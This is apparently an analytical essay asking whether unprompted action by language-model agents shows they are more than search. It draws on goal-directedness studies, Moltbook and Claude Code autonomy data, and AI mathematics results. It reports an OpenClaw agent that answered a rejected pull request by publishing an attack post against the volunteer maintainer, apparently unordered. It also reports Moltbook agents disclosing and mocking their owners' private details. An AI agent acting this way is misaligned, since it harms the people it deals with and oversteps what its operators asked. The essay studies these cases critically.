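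*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tests whether an agent's behaviour still suits its goal after the environment changes, and also probes the model's internal states for related information. Combining these methods is a promising way to tell a goal from a habit, because a habit might produce the same actions in familiar surroundings. But both papers measure how well a model pursues a goal that the researchers specified. A low score alone wouldn't show whether the model is easily distracted or has other goals.

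Research by AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, comes closer to the question of a model's own goals by testing whether models act on their preferences without being told to. All five models gave donation advice that matched their preferences, and they more often refused requests concerning organisations or other entities they liked less. On complex agent tasks, however, the researchers found no sign that a model did better work for the entities it preferred, whereas people's likes and dislikes often affect how well they do a long job.

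Szeider's lecture describes an experiment that casts doubt on what models say they want. Four models had to submit data to a checker that rejected every attempt for a new reason, and with each tool call they rated how unpleasant the task was, from 1 to 7. Some runs included a tool described as clearing "internal buffers" and restoring balance, though it only returned a reassuring message. Using it lowered the rating by 1.17 points on average, even though the task was still impossible. A tool with a neutral description had little effect. The Gemini agent's statement that it had felt "a strong internal pull" to reread its notes is therefore weak evidence that it had any such urge.

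### Habits, projects and lasting goals

Different models do different things with the same prompt, and the differences largely persist across repeated runs and some rewording. The narrow form of the objection, that everything comes from the prompt, is therefore wrong. The differences come from the weights, and so from training, which makes them borrowed only in the sense that a child's love of the violin can be borrowed from a parent.

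But most of these tendencies are more like idle habits than purposeful activity. The spiral emoji, the palindrome checkers and the repeated reading of the same files are typical of particular models, yet nothing suggests that the models were trying to achieve anything. The behaviour also changed with the setting, as Sonnet's did.

The ant project is a better candidate for a goal. Nobody had asked the agent for an algorithm with a scent that repels, and nearly every later step, including the search for bugs, makes sense as an attempt to get that algorithm to work. An observer who attributed this goal to the agent in the fifth cycle could have predicted much of what it did in the next five. The prompt had called for some kind of exploration, but the agent chose the topic, as a pupil does when told to do a project on anything she likes.

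It is harder to say how much the goal influenced the agent's behaviour, because the agent had no competing task. A stricter experiment would interrupt its work on the ants halfway through with two cycles of overdue invoices, then leave it free again with its notes intact. If the agent went back to the algorithm in most runs, even when the notes included a suggestion for an easier project, the goal would have some influence on it. If it went back only when the last note was "continue with the ants", it would be returning mostly because of the note. Neither outcome would show that the model has a goal it brings to every situation, as the bookkeeper brings her wish for a better job, and these experiments have found little sign of one.

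## What have deployed agents done that nobody asked for?

Deployed agents run into people and events that no experimenter planned, which gives them more chances to do something unexpected. But outsiders usually see only the result, and they have to take the owner's word for the agent's instructions. Researchers who leave a model without a task in the laboratory write its prompt themselves and can read everything it does.

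### A rejected contribution

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, proposed a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. It was responding to a task that the project had labelled "Good first issue", according to the programmer Willison (2026). Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors, PC Gamer reports. The agent replied with a link to a new post on its own blog, which attacked Shambaugh in about 1,100 words and accused him of prejudice. It later posted an apology.

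Six days after the attack, the agent's operator came forward anonymously. Shambaugh published the operator's statement on his blog, The Shamblog, in the series *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs, fix them and submit the fixes. The operator had also told it to set up its own scheduled reminders to check for mentions and respond to issues, and to blog often about its work. When the agent reported a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

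The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before it went up. (One line of the statement actually reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", but the lines around it suggest a missing "not".)

OpenClaw keeps a description of each agent's character in a file named SOUL.md, which goes into the prompt. Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included the headings "Have strong opinions" and "Don't stand down", along with the rule "Don't be an asshole". Another line, "An assistant with no personality is a search engine with extra steps", touches on the search view. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the file was. Getting a model to misbehave usually takes elaborate tricks to get round its training, and this file had none.

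### Who wanted the attack?

Shambaugh considers three explanations and gives his odds for each. The answers to the four questions about initiative depend on which is right.

| | The agent acted alone (75%) | The operator ordered or approved it (20%) | A person posed as an agent (5%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The closed request, probably found by a scheduled check | The closed request, then a message from the operator | The closed request |
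| Whether to attack | The model | The operator | The person |
| Means | The model, using a blog the operator had requested | Mostly the model | The person, perhaps with a chatbot |
| Goal | The operator's assignment and the character file, as the model applied them | The operator | The person |

The activity record makes the last explanation unlikely. Shambaugh's analysis on The Shamblog shows that the account was active at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours, and that the attack was published eight hours into that period. The post also followed the rejection too quickly for someone to have researched and written it by hand.

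The operator could still have ordered the attack with one short message at any point in those 59 hours. The main evidence against an order is the operator's denial, and the operator had an obvious reason to play down any involvement. The agent also wrote that corrective guidance came only after the incident, but it claimed in the same discussion to have deployed itself, so its account is weak evidence. The apology and the absence of further attacks fit an unsupervised agent better than an operator who was out to cause trouble. A 75% chance that the agent acted without an order seems reasonable, but the message logs could change that estimate a lot.

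If the operator told the truth, the agent chose to attack Shambaugh when it could have appealed politely or moved on to another project. It showed initiative in the same modest sense as a bookkeeper who chases a late payment, though with much worse judgement. Its goals are easy to trace to other people. The operator wanted it to get fixes accepted, and its character file included encouragement to push back.

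OpenClaw's standard file includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when the line "Don't stand down" had appeared or changed. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote some lines and the agent added others. If the agent wrote "Don't stand down", part of the goal came from an earlier model call.

Researchers could test how much the line "Don't stand down" mattered by running the agent repeatedly from the moment of the rejection, with and without that line in its file. This would be hard because the operator had switched between models from several companies.

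Another agent, Tom, wrote articles for Wikipedia until its editors blocked the account, according to Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*. Tom then complained on its blog that the editors doubted whether it was real enough to have chosen its subjects, and insisted, "I chose them." That may be true, but a model could easily write the same sentence if its owner had given it a list of subjects.

### A social network for agents

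Moltbook, a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Most of the agents ran on OpenClaw. By the end of March the site reported 2.36 million posts and 14.3 million comments, according to *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026). In the first few days, agents seemed to be debating their own consciousness, founding a religion called Crustafarianism and writing manifestos against humanity. Elon Musk called it "the very early stages of the singularity".

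Much of this was less spontaneous than it looked. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that security researchers found about 17,000 human accounts behind the 1.5 million agents the site claimed. A security hole also let people post as any agent.

Li tried to separate the agents that ran on their automatic schedule from those that people were steering. Moltbook's instructions ask agents to check the site at intervals of at least four hours, using the heartbeat. An agent that nobody touches should therefore post at fairly even intervals, whereas an owner who tells it to post something now will break the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation:

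CoV = standard deviation of the gaps between posts / average gap

An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours has an average gap of 4 hours and a coefficient of variation (CoV) of about 0.2. Gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours have the same average but a CoV of about 1.3. Li treated agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced.

Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3% were below 0.5 and 54.8% were above 1. These are shares of agents, not of posts, and they leave out the 82% of authors who posted fewer than five times. Shambaugh, among others, misquotes the study as showing that about 54% of Moltbook activity came from humans masquerading as bots, which Li did not measure.

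Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines. None came from an agent with clearly regular timing. The first posts about consciousness, Crustafarianism and cryptocurrency came from agents that posted at irregular times. The phrase "my human", which readers had found touching, appeared in the site's instructions to agents.

### Is an irregular agent a steered agent?

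Regular timing is good evidence of automation, because few people would post on the half-hour all day and night for a week. Lewis objects that irregular timing doesn't show the absence of automation. An agent may run off schedule because another agent mentioned it, the site limited its requests, or its owner's laptop was shut. It may also run on time and choose not to post.

That last possibility is a serious problem for the method. Imagine an agent that wakes at fixed intervals and posts with probability p each time, with no human involved. The gaps between its posts then have

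CoV = √(1 − p)

An agent that posts at half of its heartbeats has a CoV of about 0.71, and one that posts at a tenth of them has a CoV of 0.95. The CoV falls below 0.5 only if the agent posts at more than three-quarters of its heartbeats. It can easily exceed 1 if the agent posts in bursts when a discussion interests it. Li's test therefore picks out agents that post almost every time they wake. An agent that often decides not to post looks more like one that a person is steering, even though such decisions are much of what initiative requires.

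Other measurements support the objection. *Form Without Function* (2026) examined 100 of the most active agents that kept going and found irregular timing in 99. Yet their median gap between actions was under four minutes, and the busiest agent's was 0.012 seconds, far too fast for anyone typing. (That study counted comments as well as posts, while Li used only posts.)

Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, matched 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts. They flagged 20.1% of the agents as possibly controlled by humans when they looked only at irregular gaps between posts, and 8.8% when they combined several signs. Over 60% of their agents had posted only once or twice, too few times to show a rhythm, so the difference from Li's 54.8% may come partly from which agents each study included.

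Li's main check on the method relied on an unplanned outage. A security breach took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours by Li's count, though the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. Afterwards every agent needed a new login. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li concludes that steered agents came back first. Elsewhere in the paper, though, Li describes heartbeat-driven agents as resuming before the human operators did. In any case, attentive owners would have reconnected their agents sooner whether or not they were also dictating the posts.

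The argument about the anti-human manifestos has a similar weakness. They came from an agent with intermediate timing, but Li attributes them to people because their share of posts fell to about a seventh of its earlier level after the shutdown. Use of the phrase "my human" also fell, to about a quarter, but Li attributes that fall to the site's instructions. We can't tell from a fall in popularity which explanation is right. A post about consciousness doesn't need a human behind it either, since copies of Claude readily took up the subject when Anthropic left them to talk to each other.

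People steered some of what happened on Moltbook, but nobody knows how much. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* concludes that researchers can't determine whether a given agent is autonomous, directed or operated by a person, because the site doesn't check.

### What a timestamp leaves out

Even perfect timing data would show only what triggered an action, and perhaps something about the decision to act. Four accounts produced about a third of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all of them on one day. When several of these accounts commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart. Software must have sent the comments, but presumably some person wanted them sent. Similarly, an agent can post an advertisement every four hours because its owner wrote "promote my coin" in its files. *When Agents Talk* (2026) argues that owners' files determine what Moltbook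 agents believe and discuss, so the agents are more like programmable characters than independent actors.

Owners also influence their agents without writing any instructions. Luo and colleagues compared agents' posts with their owners' tweets on 43 features, such as topics, mood and style, and found a significant match on 37. The matches were weak, with the strongest topic correlation at 0.17, for cryptocurrency. But they were about as strong among agents with no public profile text, and the researchers think agents probably pick up their owners' habits through everyday use. Owners' private files might still explain some of the similarity.

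One of Lewis's examples shows how hard it can be to separate the sources of an agent's goal. An agent called AI-Noon, which worked for a Muslim household in Singapore, described the *isnād*, the chain of narrators that Islamic scholars examine before they trust a report about the Prophet. Another agent, eudaemon_0, applied the idea to checking who had written and reviewed a piece of software. The word *isnād* soon appeared in more than 4,600 posts and comments by other agents. Lewis found two comments by eudaemon_0, 704 and 763 characters long, posted less than a millisecond apart, so nobody was typing them.

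Probably nobody asked for Islamic scholarship to be used as a security method. If nobody did, eudaemon_0's model made the connection and determined the timing of the post, after a timer or another agent's message had triggered a call to the model. The agent could do only what the site allowed, mainly post, comment and vote. The combination was new, but the interest in security and the religious vocabulary both came from people. eudaemon_0's owner was using it to build a security tool for agents, and AI-Noon's owner had put prayer reminders and Sufi teachings into its harness.

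Some unrequested acts probably served no goal. Luo and colleagues used a language model to search the posts for private information about owners, and found it in posts by 34.6% of the agents. The details included jobs, illnesses and money troubles. When people checked a sample of the flagged posts, 12% had been flagged by mistake. Nearly half of the posts were negative about the owner or mocked them, which few owners would request, though some may have agreed to the disclosures. The most likely explanation is that the site encouraged agents to talk about helping their humans, and the models used whatever information they had.

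### How long do agents work alone?

Moltbook was unusual, and most agents do ordinary work. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code and with other companies' agents that use Anthropic's models. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, and agents have probably become more independent since.

Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds. A turn runs from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The longest one in a thousand turns lasted more than about 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025, and more than 45 minutes by early January. The increase was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, which suggests that users' habits mattered as well as the models' abilities.

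Experienced users gave the agent more freedom but also interrupted it more. New users let it run without approving each action in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Interruptions rose with experience from 5% of turns to around 9%. Anthropic attributes this to beginners checking each step before it happens, while experienced users watch and step in when something goes wrong.

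Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did this more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. In a sample of these stops, it offered the user a choice between approaches 35% of the time and sought approval before acting 11% of the time. Users' most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical information or a correction.

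These figures are about autonomy in the engineering sense. In a typical Claude Code turn, the user starts the work and sets the goal. The model chooses most of the means and decides whether to continue or ask, though Anthropic trains it to ask when a task is ambiguous. The length of a turn doesn't show whether the model did something unwanted, since a 45-minute turn may contain only what the user wanted and a ten-second turn could delete the wrong folder. Anthropic's later study, of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, is also about agents that people direct. It examines how well people without coding experience can guide them.

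Anthropic's data on other companies' agents include behaviour slightly closer to unprompted action. Claude rated nearly a million tool calls for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Groups of calls that checked computer systems at regular intervals averaged 8.0, and those that monitored email and alerted someone to urgent messages averaged 7.5. Always-on assistants do this kind of work, but somebody must have set them up to do it.

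A person appeared to be involved in 73% of the calls, but Claude tended to overestimate human involvement, so the true share is probably lower. 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible, or about 8,000 in the sample. Anthropic could see only single calls, so it couldn't trace actions back to the requests that led to them, which we would need to do to count unrequested acts.

### Counting the quiet cases

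The Rathbun story spread because it was strange and because its target wrote about it well. People don't write blog posts about agents that accept a rejection and move on. We don't know how many agents have had code rejected, so one known attack could mean that one rejection in a hundred leads to an attack, or one in a million. The leaks on Moltbook are more informative because Luo and colleagues searched every post by a known set of agents and could calculate a rate. But that rate applies to one site in its first week, when many owners were enthusiasts trying something new.

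News coverage can distort individual cases as well as their frequency. A reporter at the technology site Ars Technica used AI while covering the Rathbun affair and published invented quotations attributed to Shambaugh, and the site withdrew the article. An investigation that Li cites traced some of the most famous Moltbook screenshots to human marketing accounts and found that others showed posts that had never been on Moltbook.

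People may understate or overstate how much they steered an agent. Someone who wants attention may credit the agent with their own idea, and an owner whose agent has done well may claim to have planned it. A useful record would contain every message from the owner and the full prompt for each call, including the character file as it stood at the time. With that record for the eight hours before Rathbun's post, Shambaugh could check whether the operator had ordered it instead of estimating the odds.

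## Does initiative show that language models are more than search?

If MJ Rathbun's operator told the truth, an AI agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer, and nobody had asked it to. No encyclopaedia behaves like that, which seems to refute the idea that language models are the next generation of search. The argument looks like this:

1. A reference work acts only when someone consults it.
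2. A harnessed model sometimes acts when nobody has consulted it.
3. So a harnessed model is not a reference work.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but it says less about language models than it seems to.

### What the argument proves

If "acts" means only doing something unasked, the premise about reference works is false. An encyclopaedia whose publisher emails out an article every morning does something unasked, and it is still a reference work. If the mailing software made it something else, any publisher could stop an encyclopaedia from being a reference work by adding a timer and a list of addresses, and the argument's conclusion would matter little.

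A better version replaces "acts" with "acts on initiative", meaning that the system makes a choice that depends on a goal. An encyclopaedia never makes such a choice, even with a timer, but an assistant that finds a forgotten invoice does, so a harnessed model is not a kind of reference work.

That much seems right, but the conclusion is about the whole system, while the search view is about the language model. A solicitor's office writes to its clients unasked, but that doesn't make its filing cabinets more than storage. List similarly says that if an AI system has free will, it belongs to the system as a whole and not to the computer running it, just as a person has free will and a brain doesn't.

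Shalizi retells a story about how different a whole can be from its parts. In January 1956, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon had designed a program called Logic Theorist but were still waiting for their computer, so they ran the program on people. Simon's wife, their three children and some graduate students each got a card with one subroutine or part of the memory, and followed it when called. Together they proved theorems, although the youngest child was nine. A whole can also lack what its parts have, since the program had none of the wishes of the people running it.

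We can see what the model contributes by replacing it with an encyclopaedia lookup. An always-on assistant then becomes useless, so its useful choices must come from the model. The same replacement would also ruin an agent that works only on request. If the bookkeeper asked about invoice 1047, the lookup would never search again by amount. The evidence that a model does more than look things up is its choice of steps, and that evidence is just as good when a person started the work.

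### Content, process or purpose?

The search view combines claims about content, process and purpose. We learn almost nothing about content from the fact that an assistant acts unprompted. Suppose an assistant warns its owner at three o'clock that two meetings clash. If the owner had asked about clashes a minute earlier, the message might have been the same word for word. It draws on the calendar and on what the model learned from human writing, whoever or whatever triggered the model.

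Running a model on a timer doesn't change how it produces text. Developers may use reinforcement learning to teach a model when to speak without being asked, and that does change the distribution it samples from. But then the training is the evidence that the model does more than search, and it would be equally good evidence if the model only answered questions.

Initiative bears mainly on whether a model has purposes of its own. When a chatbot answers a question, the user's purpose explains why there is an answer, so we don't need to suppose that the chatbot has a purpose too. Farrell and colleagues (2025) noted, as one example of how much large models depend on people, that even the newest reasoning models "regularly begin from dialogue with their human users". An always-on assistant often starts without such dialogue and sends a message no user had in mind, so the user's purpose only partly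 explains the message.

How strongly a useful warning suggests that an assistant has a goal depends on what else could have produced the warning. Suppose an assistant pursuing its owner's interests would send a useful warning on 60% of the occasions that call for one, and a simple keyword rule would do so on 5%. One useful warning then favours the goal over the rule by 12 to 1. If we had thought the two equally likely beforehand, the probability that the assistant has the goal would rise to 12/13, or about 92%.

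An assistant that cares about its owner's interests for its own reasons might send the warning on 60% of occasions, and so might one that pursues those interests only because its developer trained it to. The ratio is then 1 to 1, so the warning is no evidence of whether the goal is the assistant's own or its developer's.

Unprompted action that is sensitive to a goal can therefore count against the claim that such a system lacks even the kind of goal a thermostat has. It doesn't show that the system is self-motivated. Farrell and Shalizi call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making, and their view is compatible with a dot that looks for ways to help because OpenAI built it to do so.

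### A catalogue wired to motors

The best answer for defenders of the search view is that a catalogue wired to motors is still a catalogue. In a library whose card catalogue controls mechanical arms, a sensor might find a worn card at night, and an arm might fetch the book so that a librarian can copy out the details in the morning. The arms would move while the building was empty, but it would be silly to conclude that the catalogue has plans. Shalizi likewise dismisses the fear that language models will grow into uncontrollable intelligences, comparing it to nightmares about card catalogues going feral.

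The argument from initiative can't refute this answer as long as the answer is only about the model, because a harness doesn't change the model's weights, just as motors don't change what is on the cards.

The answer is weaker when applied to the whole system. In a passage List quotes, Dennett describes a person as roughly a hundred trillion cells, each "a mindless mechanism". A neuron wired to a muscle is still a neuron, but it doesn't follow that a person is only a collection of neurons in the sense that matters. We have to look at what the parts do together.

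A catalogue and a language model behave differently when connected to motors. The catalogue gives the same card for the same heading, whatever happened last time. If a reader has borrowed the book, a robotic arm controlled by the catalogue will keep reaching for an empty space unless an engineer planned for that. When a language model searches by invoice number and finds nothing, its next output changes, and often suits the new situation. Calling the model a catalogue assumes that it contributes no more than a catalogue would, which is what the two sides disagree about.

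Bureaucracies are a better comparison for a system that acts unprompted, and they are already part of the search view. A tax office sends unrequested demands, and it notices missing payments much as a dot notices missing invoices. Farrell and Shalizi deny that such institutions have intentions, although people have long talked as if they did. By this comparison, even the whole assistant might be a social technology, and its unprompted messages would be no more surprising than a tax bill.

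But a tax office notices a missing payment because an official looked for it or wrote a rule to find it. The dot probably had no such rule for the freelancer's invoice, so something in the assistant did part of an official's job, and the swap with the encyclopaedia suggests it was the model. Comparing the assistant to a bureaucracy doesn't settle whether the model is more like the files or the officials.

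### Starting things and solving things

Initiative is also weak evidence of intelligence. A smoke alarm can wake a family without being asked, and it needs only a sensor and a siren. The alarm doesn't choose to act for the sake of a goal, but even doing that takes very little intelligence. An assistant might correctly decide when to remind its owner about a bill and be hopeless at everything else.

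Some extremely strong problem-solvers, however, wait for a request. After OpenAI announced in September 2026 that its models had solved one of the most famous problems in mathematics, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he never expected anyone to need him to prove a theorem again. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI the End of Math As We Know It?* (2026) quotes him as saying that humans are "forevermore dethroned" as the world's main provers of theorems. Humans may still decide which theorems to prove.

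An experiment that Anthropic described in August 2026 shows how much ability a model can have without taking the initiative. Jarred Sumner, an employee who is not a mathematician, asked an unreleased version of Claude to "take a real stab" at the Riemann hypothesis, the 1859 conjecture that the zeros of a certain function, which determine how the prime numbers are distributed, all lie on one line. Claude tried 650 ideas, and none worked. Sumner told it to try again, and it spent a day and a half coordinating about 60 subagents (other instances of Claude working on parts of the job). Sumner contributed mostly by sending messages such as "keep going" and "believe in yourself".

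Claude proved that at least 67.2% of the zeros are on the critical line, though it didn't prove the Riemann hypothesis itself. The best previous figure was 41.6%, and specialists had worked on this bound for decades, so the result took great ability. But Claude seems to have needed a non-mathematician to tell it to carry on, although a timer could have sent the same messages.

A definition by the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, published in 2007, makes the relationship clearer. They define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and write it as a sum over environments:

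intelligence of π = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there, on a scale from 0 to 1. K is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, so simpler environments count for more. K can't be computed in general, so the formula defines intelligence without giving a practical test for it.

In this framework the agent and the environment take turns, and an agent can use its turn to do nothing. Initiative earns a reward only in environments where something needs doing and nobody asks for it. Suppose, to simplify greatly, that these environments carry half the total weight. A solver that always waits to be asked might score 0.9 when someone asks and 0 when nobody does, averaging 0.45. A smoke alarm, which acts unasked, might score 0 when someone asks and 0.02 when nobody does, averaging 0.01. If the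 solver learned to start useful work unasked and scored 0.6 when nobody asks, its average would rise to 0.75. Initiative can add to intelligence on this definition, but a system can have a lot of either and very little of the other.

The philosopher Luciano Floridi suggested in 2023, as List reports, that current AI systems show a new form of agency without any human-like intelligence. Floridi thinks of AI as a way to solve problems without needing to be intelligent. On that view, an assistant could run a freelancer's accounts and prove theorems, all unprompted, and still have no intelligence. Legg and Hutter, by contrast, count success at achieving goals as intelligence, however the system manages it. More examples of initiative will not settle this disagreement, because the two sides would describe the same example differently.

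The search view has its own standard for intelligence, which owes much to the psychologist Alison Gopnik (Shalizi calls the whole position "Gopnikism"). By that standard, an intelligent agent has to build new models of the world and come up with new goals, besides perceiving and acting. Farrell and colleagues think that both humans and other animals do this, so the standard can't be impossibly high.

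An assistant with access to mail and bank records perceives and acts on a small part of the world. When it stores a note that a customer pays through its parent company, it makes a small new model of that world, which it can correct if the customer gets a new owner. It is harder to show that the assistant forms new goals, because drafting a forgotten invoice is a new task that serves an aim the developer and the owner had already supplied.

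Claude's work on the zeros is a better candidate. Sumner had asked for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. After finding the new bound, Claude had its subagents look for counterexamples and prove the result again from scratch. It downloaded 54 papers to check that the bound was new, offered to write a paper, and recommended that a human expert check the result. For part of the project, Claude was working towards something that no one had requested. But this goal was close to the original request and lasted only until the project ended, which is much less than people imagine when they think of a machine with ambitions.

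### Results that nobody had written down

The content claim requires different evidence, namely output that nobody had written before. Mathematics is a good place to look because a computer can check whether a proof is correct and experts can usually find out whether it is new.

Much of the early evidence favoured the search view. AI tools helped to move about 100 of the many open problems left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős into the "solved" column of a website. According to Scientific American, most of this help was an enhanced form of literature search. Novaknown's *Machines Verify Claude's Riemann Hypothesis Proof That No Human Has Read* (2026) reports that the mathematician Terence Tao tracked 32 AI solutions to Erdős problems, and that 14 turned out to be in earlier papers, leaving 18 that had not been found there.

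Castelvecchi (2026) wrote in a May *Nature* feature, *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?*, that the systems were mostly rehashing techniques from the literature. In August, Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) sorted the results up to then into counterexamples and new applications of known techniques. Both descriptions allow that the results were new. A model can take all its techniques from people and still reach a theorem that no person had.

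The invariant subspace problem is a clear case. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis. The axis is an invariant subspace, a smaller part of a space that an operation maps into itself. In a complex space with a finite number of dimensions greater than one, every linear operation has an invariant subspace other than zero and the whole space. Mathematicians wanted to know whether the same is true in an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, a space with well-behaved lengths and angles that is important in physics. The question covers only operations that never stretch a length by more than some fixed factor, and subspaces that contain their limit points.

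*¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026), an article on the Spanish mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras, traces the history of the invariant subspace problem. In 1954, Aronszajn and Smith proved that every operator in one important class has a nontrivial invariant subspace. In the 1980s, Per Enflo and Charles Read showed that some operators on more general spaces have none. Two mathematicians announced a proof for Hilbert spaces in 2013, but within days someone found a gap in it, and they withdrew the paper.

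On December 2, 2026, Anthropic posted five pages in which Claude constructs an operator with no nontrivial invariant subspace, so the answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) describes a rerun of the formal proof in three separate proof checkers, all of which accepted it. The audit also notes that two 2023 preprints, one by Enflo, had claimed the opposite. A system that only retrieved what people had written about the problem would have reported that it was open or repeated the wrong answer.

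Claude had earlier work to draw on, however. In October, OpenAI had published a related construction for hyperinvariant subspaces, which are invariant under every operator that commutes with the original one. Claude read the construction on November 5, while working on the problem, and had a proof by November 14.

The difference between the two constructions shows what it had to add. OpenAI kept the blocks of its operator apart using projections, which flatten a space onto a smaller part of itself. These projections commute with the operator, so TP = PT, where T is the operator and P a projection. For any point x already in the smaller part, Px = x, and therefore

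Tx = T(Px) = P(Tx)

So Tx is in the smaller part too, and the smaller part is an invariant subspace. OpenAI could accept that because it only had to rule out the special kind of invariant subspace. Claude had to rule out all of them, so it replaced this step with small perturbations that link copies of the same block.

Defenders of the search view can reply that this is still recombination, and that recombination often produces new things. There are about 166 million ways to choose three techniques from 1,000, and mathematicians can't have tried more than a tiny fraction of them. Claude's bound on the zeros came from combining recent work by Aryan, a series of papers by Baluyot, Goldston and others, and a paper by Bombieri from 2000. Farrell and colleagues predicted something similar when they wrote that large models might reveal patterns "invisible to any particular human".

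The reply saves the content claim by weakening it. Human mathematicians also learn their techniques from other people, so if a search engine can recombine what others have written, the claim no longer distinguishes a language model from a professor. The reply also uses "search" in two senses. It can mean finding a document that already exists, or looking through 166 million combinations for one that yields a proof, which requires recognising a result that no document contains. Chess programs also search in the second sense, and they aren't considered libraries.

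Shalizi makes the point more subtly, using the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living individual, and intellect, which is intelligence that people have stored in shared forms. The alphabet is an example of intellect, since millions of people have learned it who could never have invented it. Shalizi expects large models to offer stored intellect and not creative intelligence. The papers behind the bound on the zeros were stored intellect, but number theorists had access to the same papers and had not found the bound.

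Some mathematicians think language models do more than recombine existing ideas. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, Erdős's proposed limit on how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model used ideas from algebraic number theory, which seems to have little to do with plane geometry. In OpenAI's announcement, quoted by Physics World, the number theorist Arul Shankar said that current models can have "original ingenious ideas". Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that in July the mathematician Levent Alpöge used Claude Fable 5 to find a counterexample to another old problem, the Jacobian conjecture.

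These successes count against the prediction that statistical models will be weak on anything genuinely new, but mathematics has an unusual advantage. Farrell and Shalizi warn that a model may give no sign that it has moved outside familiar territory. In mathematics, a proof checker gives that sign, so a system can fail hundreds of times without harm. If each new idea has one chance in 1,000 of working, 650 ideas give a 48% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.999^650), and 5,000 ideas give more than 99%. The prediction may hold up better where no such check exists. For example, Farrell and Shalizi describe a government office that uses a language model to summarise public comments. The model is good at finding common themes, but it may miss the one odd comment that identifies a new problem.

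By September, the mathematician Timothy Gowers was calling AI's mathematical results extraordinarily impressive while noting that the famous ones were counterexamples, according to The Next Web's *The AI maths breakthroughs everyone quotes are counterexamples, not proofs*. He made no claim about what models would never do. Two months later, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, a result that is not a counterexample. Pagel (2026) describes the result in *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* as four pages of text and about 17 million lines of formal proof. Nobody has read all of it, so nobody can yet say how much of it recombines known techniques.

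New mathematics and initiative turn out to be largely independent, as the table shows.

| Output | Did anyone ask for it? | Had people already written it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Known solution to an Erdős problem | Yes | Yes |
| Forgotten invoice | No | The facts were in the freelancer's emails |
| New bound on the zeros | No, Sumner had asked for something harder | No |
| Invariant subspace counterexample | Presumably | No |

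Initiative alone does not show that a language model is more than search. The freelancer's dot acted without being prompted, but it produced an invoice, and a chatbot that only replies to prompts could have written the same five pages about invariant subspaces.

### From encyclopaedia to assistant

The two tests for a difference in kind are whether there is a gap that no intermediate case could fill, and whether explaining the more complex system requires words such as "goal" and "belief". We can apply both to a series that runs from an encyclopaedia, through a news alert and a chatbot, to an always-on assistant.

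| | Encyclopaedia | News alert | Chatbot | Always-on assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts without a request | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Handles cases that nobody listed | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Responds to the results of its actions | No | No | Only if the user reports them | Yes |
| Needs goals and beliefs to explain it | No | No | Arguably, within a conversation | Yes, over whole tasks |

The ability to start without a request doesn't increase steadily along the series. The news alert has it and the chatbot doesn't, although the chatbot is far more like the assistant in every other row. A publisher could also add this ability to an encyclopaedia in an afternoon. There is nothing halfway between sending no messages and sending one, but the gap is like the one between a book without an index and a book with one.

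The ability to handle unlisted cases is a more promising place to look for a difference in kind. Suppose a programmer replaces the keyword in the interest-rate news alert with a small language model that judges whether each story matters to the user. Later versions could read the user's bank letters, then draft an email to the lender, then send it after approval. Engineers could build all of these versions and others in between, so it would be hard to name the one at which the alert became an assistant.

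An agent loop runs a whole number of times, so feedback increases in steps, just as the number of protons does from chlorine to argon. But an extra proton always makes a different element with its own chemistry, whereas an extra model call often just gives the agent another chance to correct a mistake. Feedback can also be partial, since a harness might return the results of only half of an agent's actions, or one in a hundred. The series has no clear gap, so Adler would call the difference in kind superficial even where one system has a property that another lacks.

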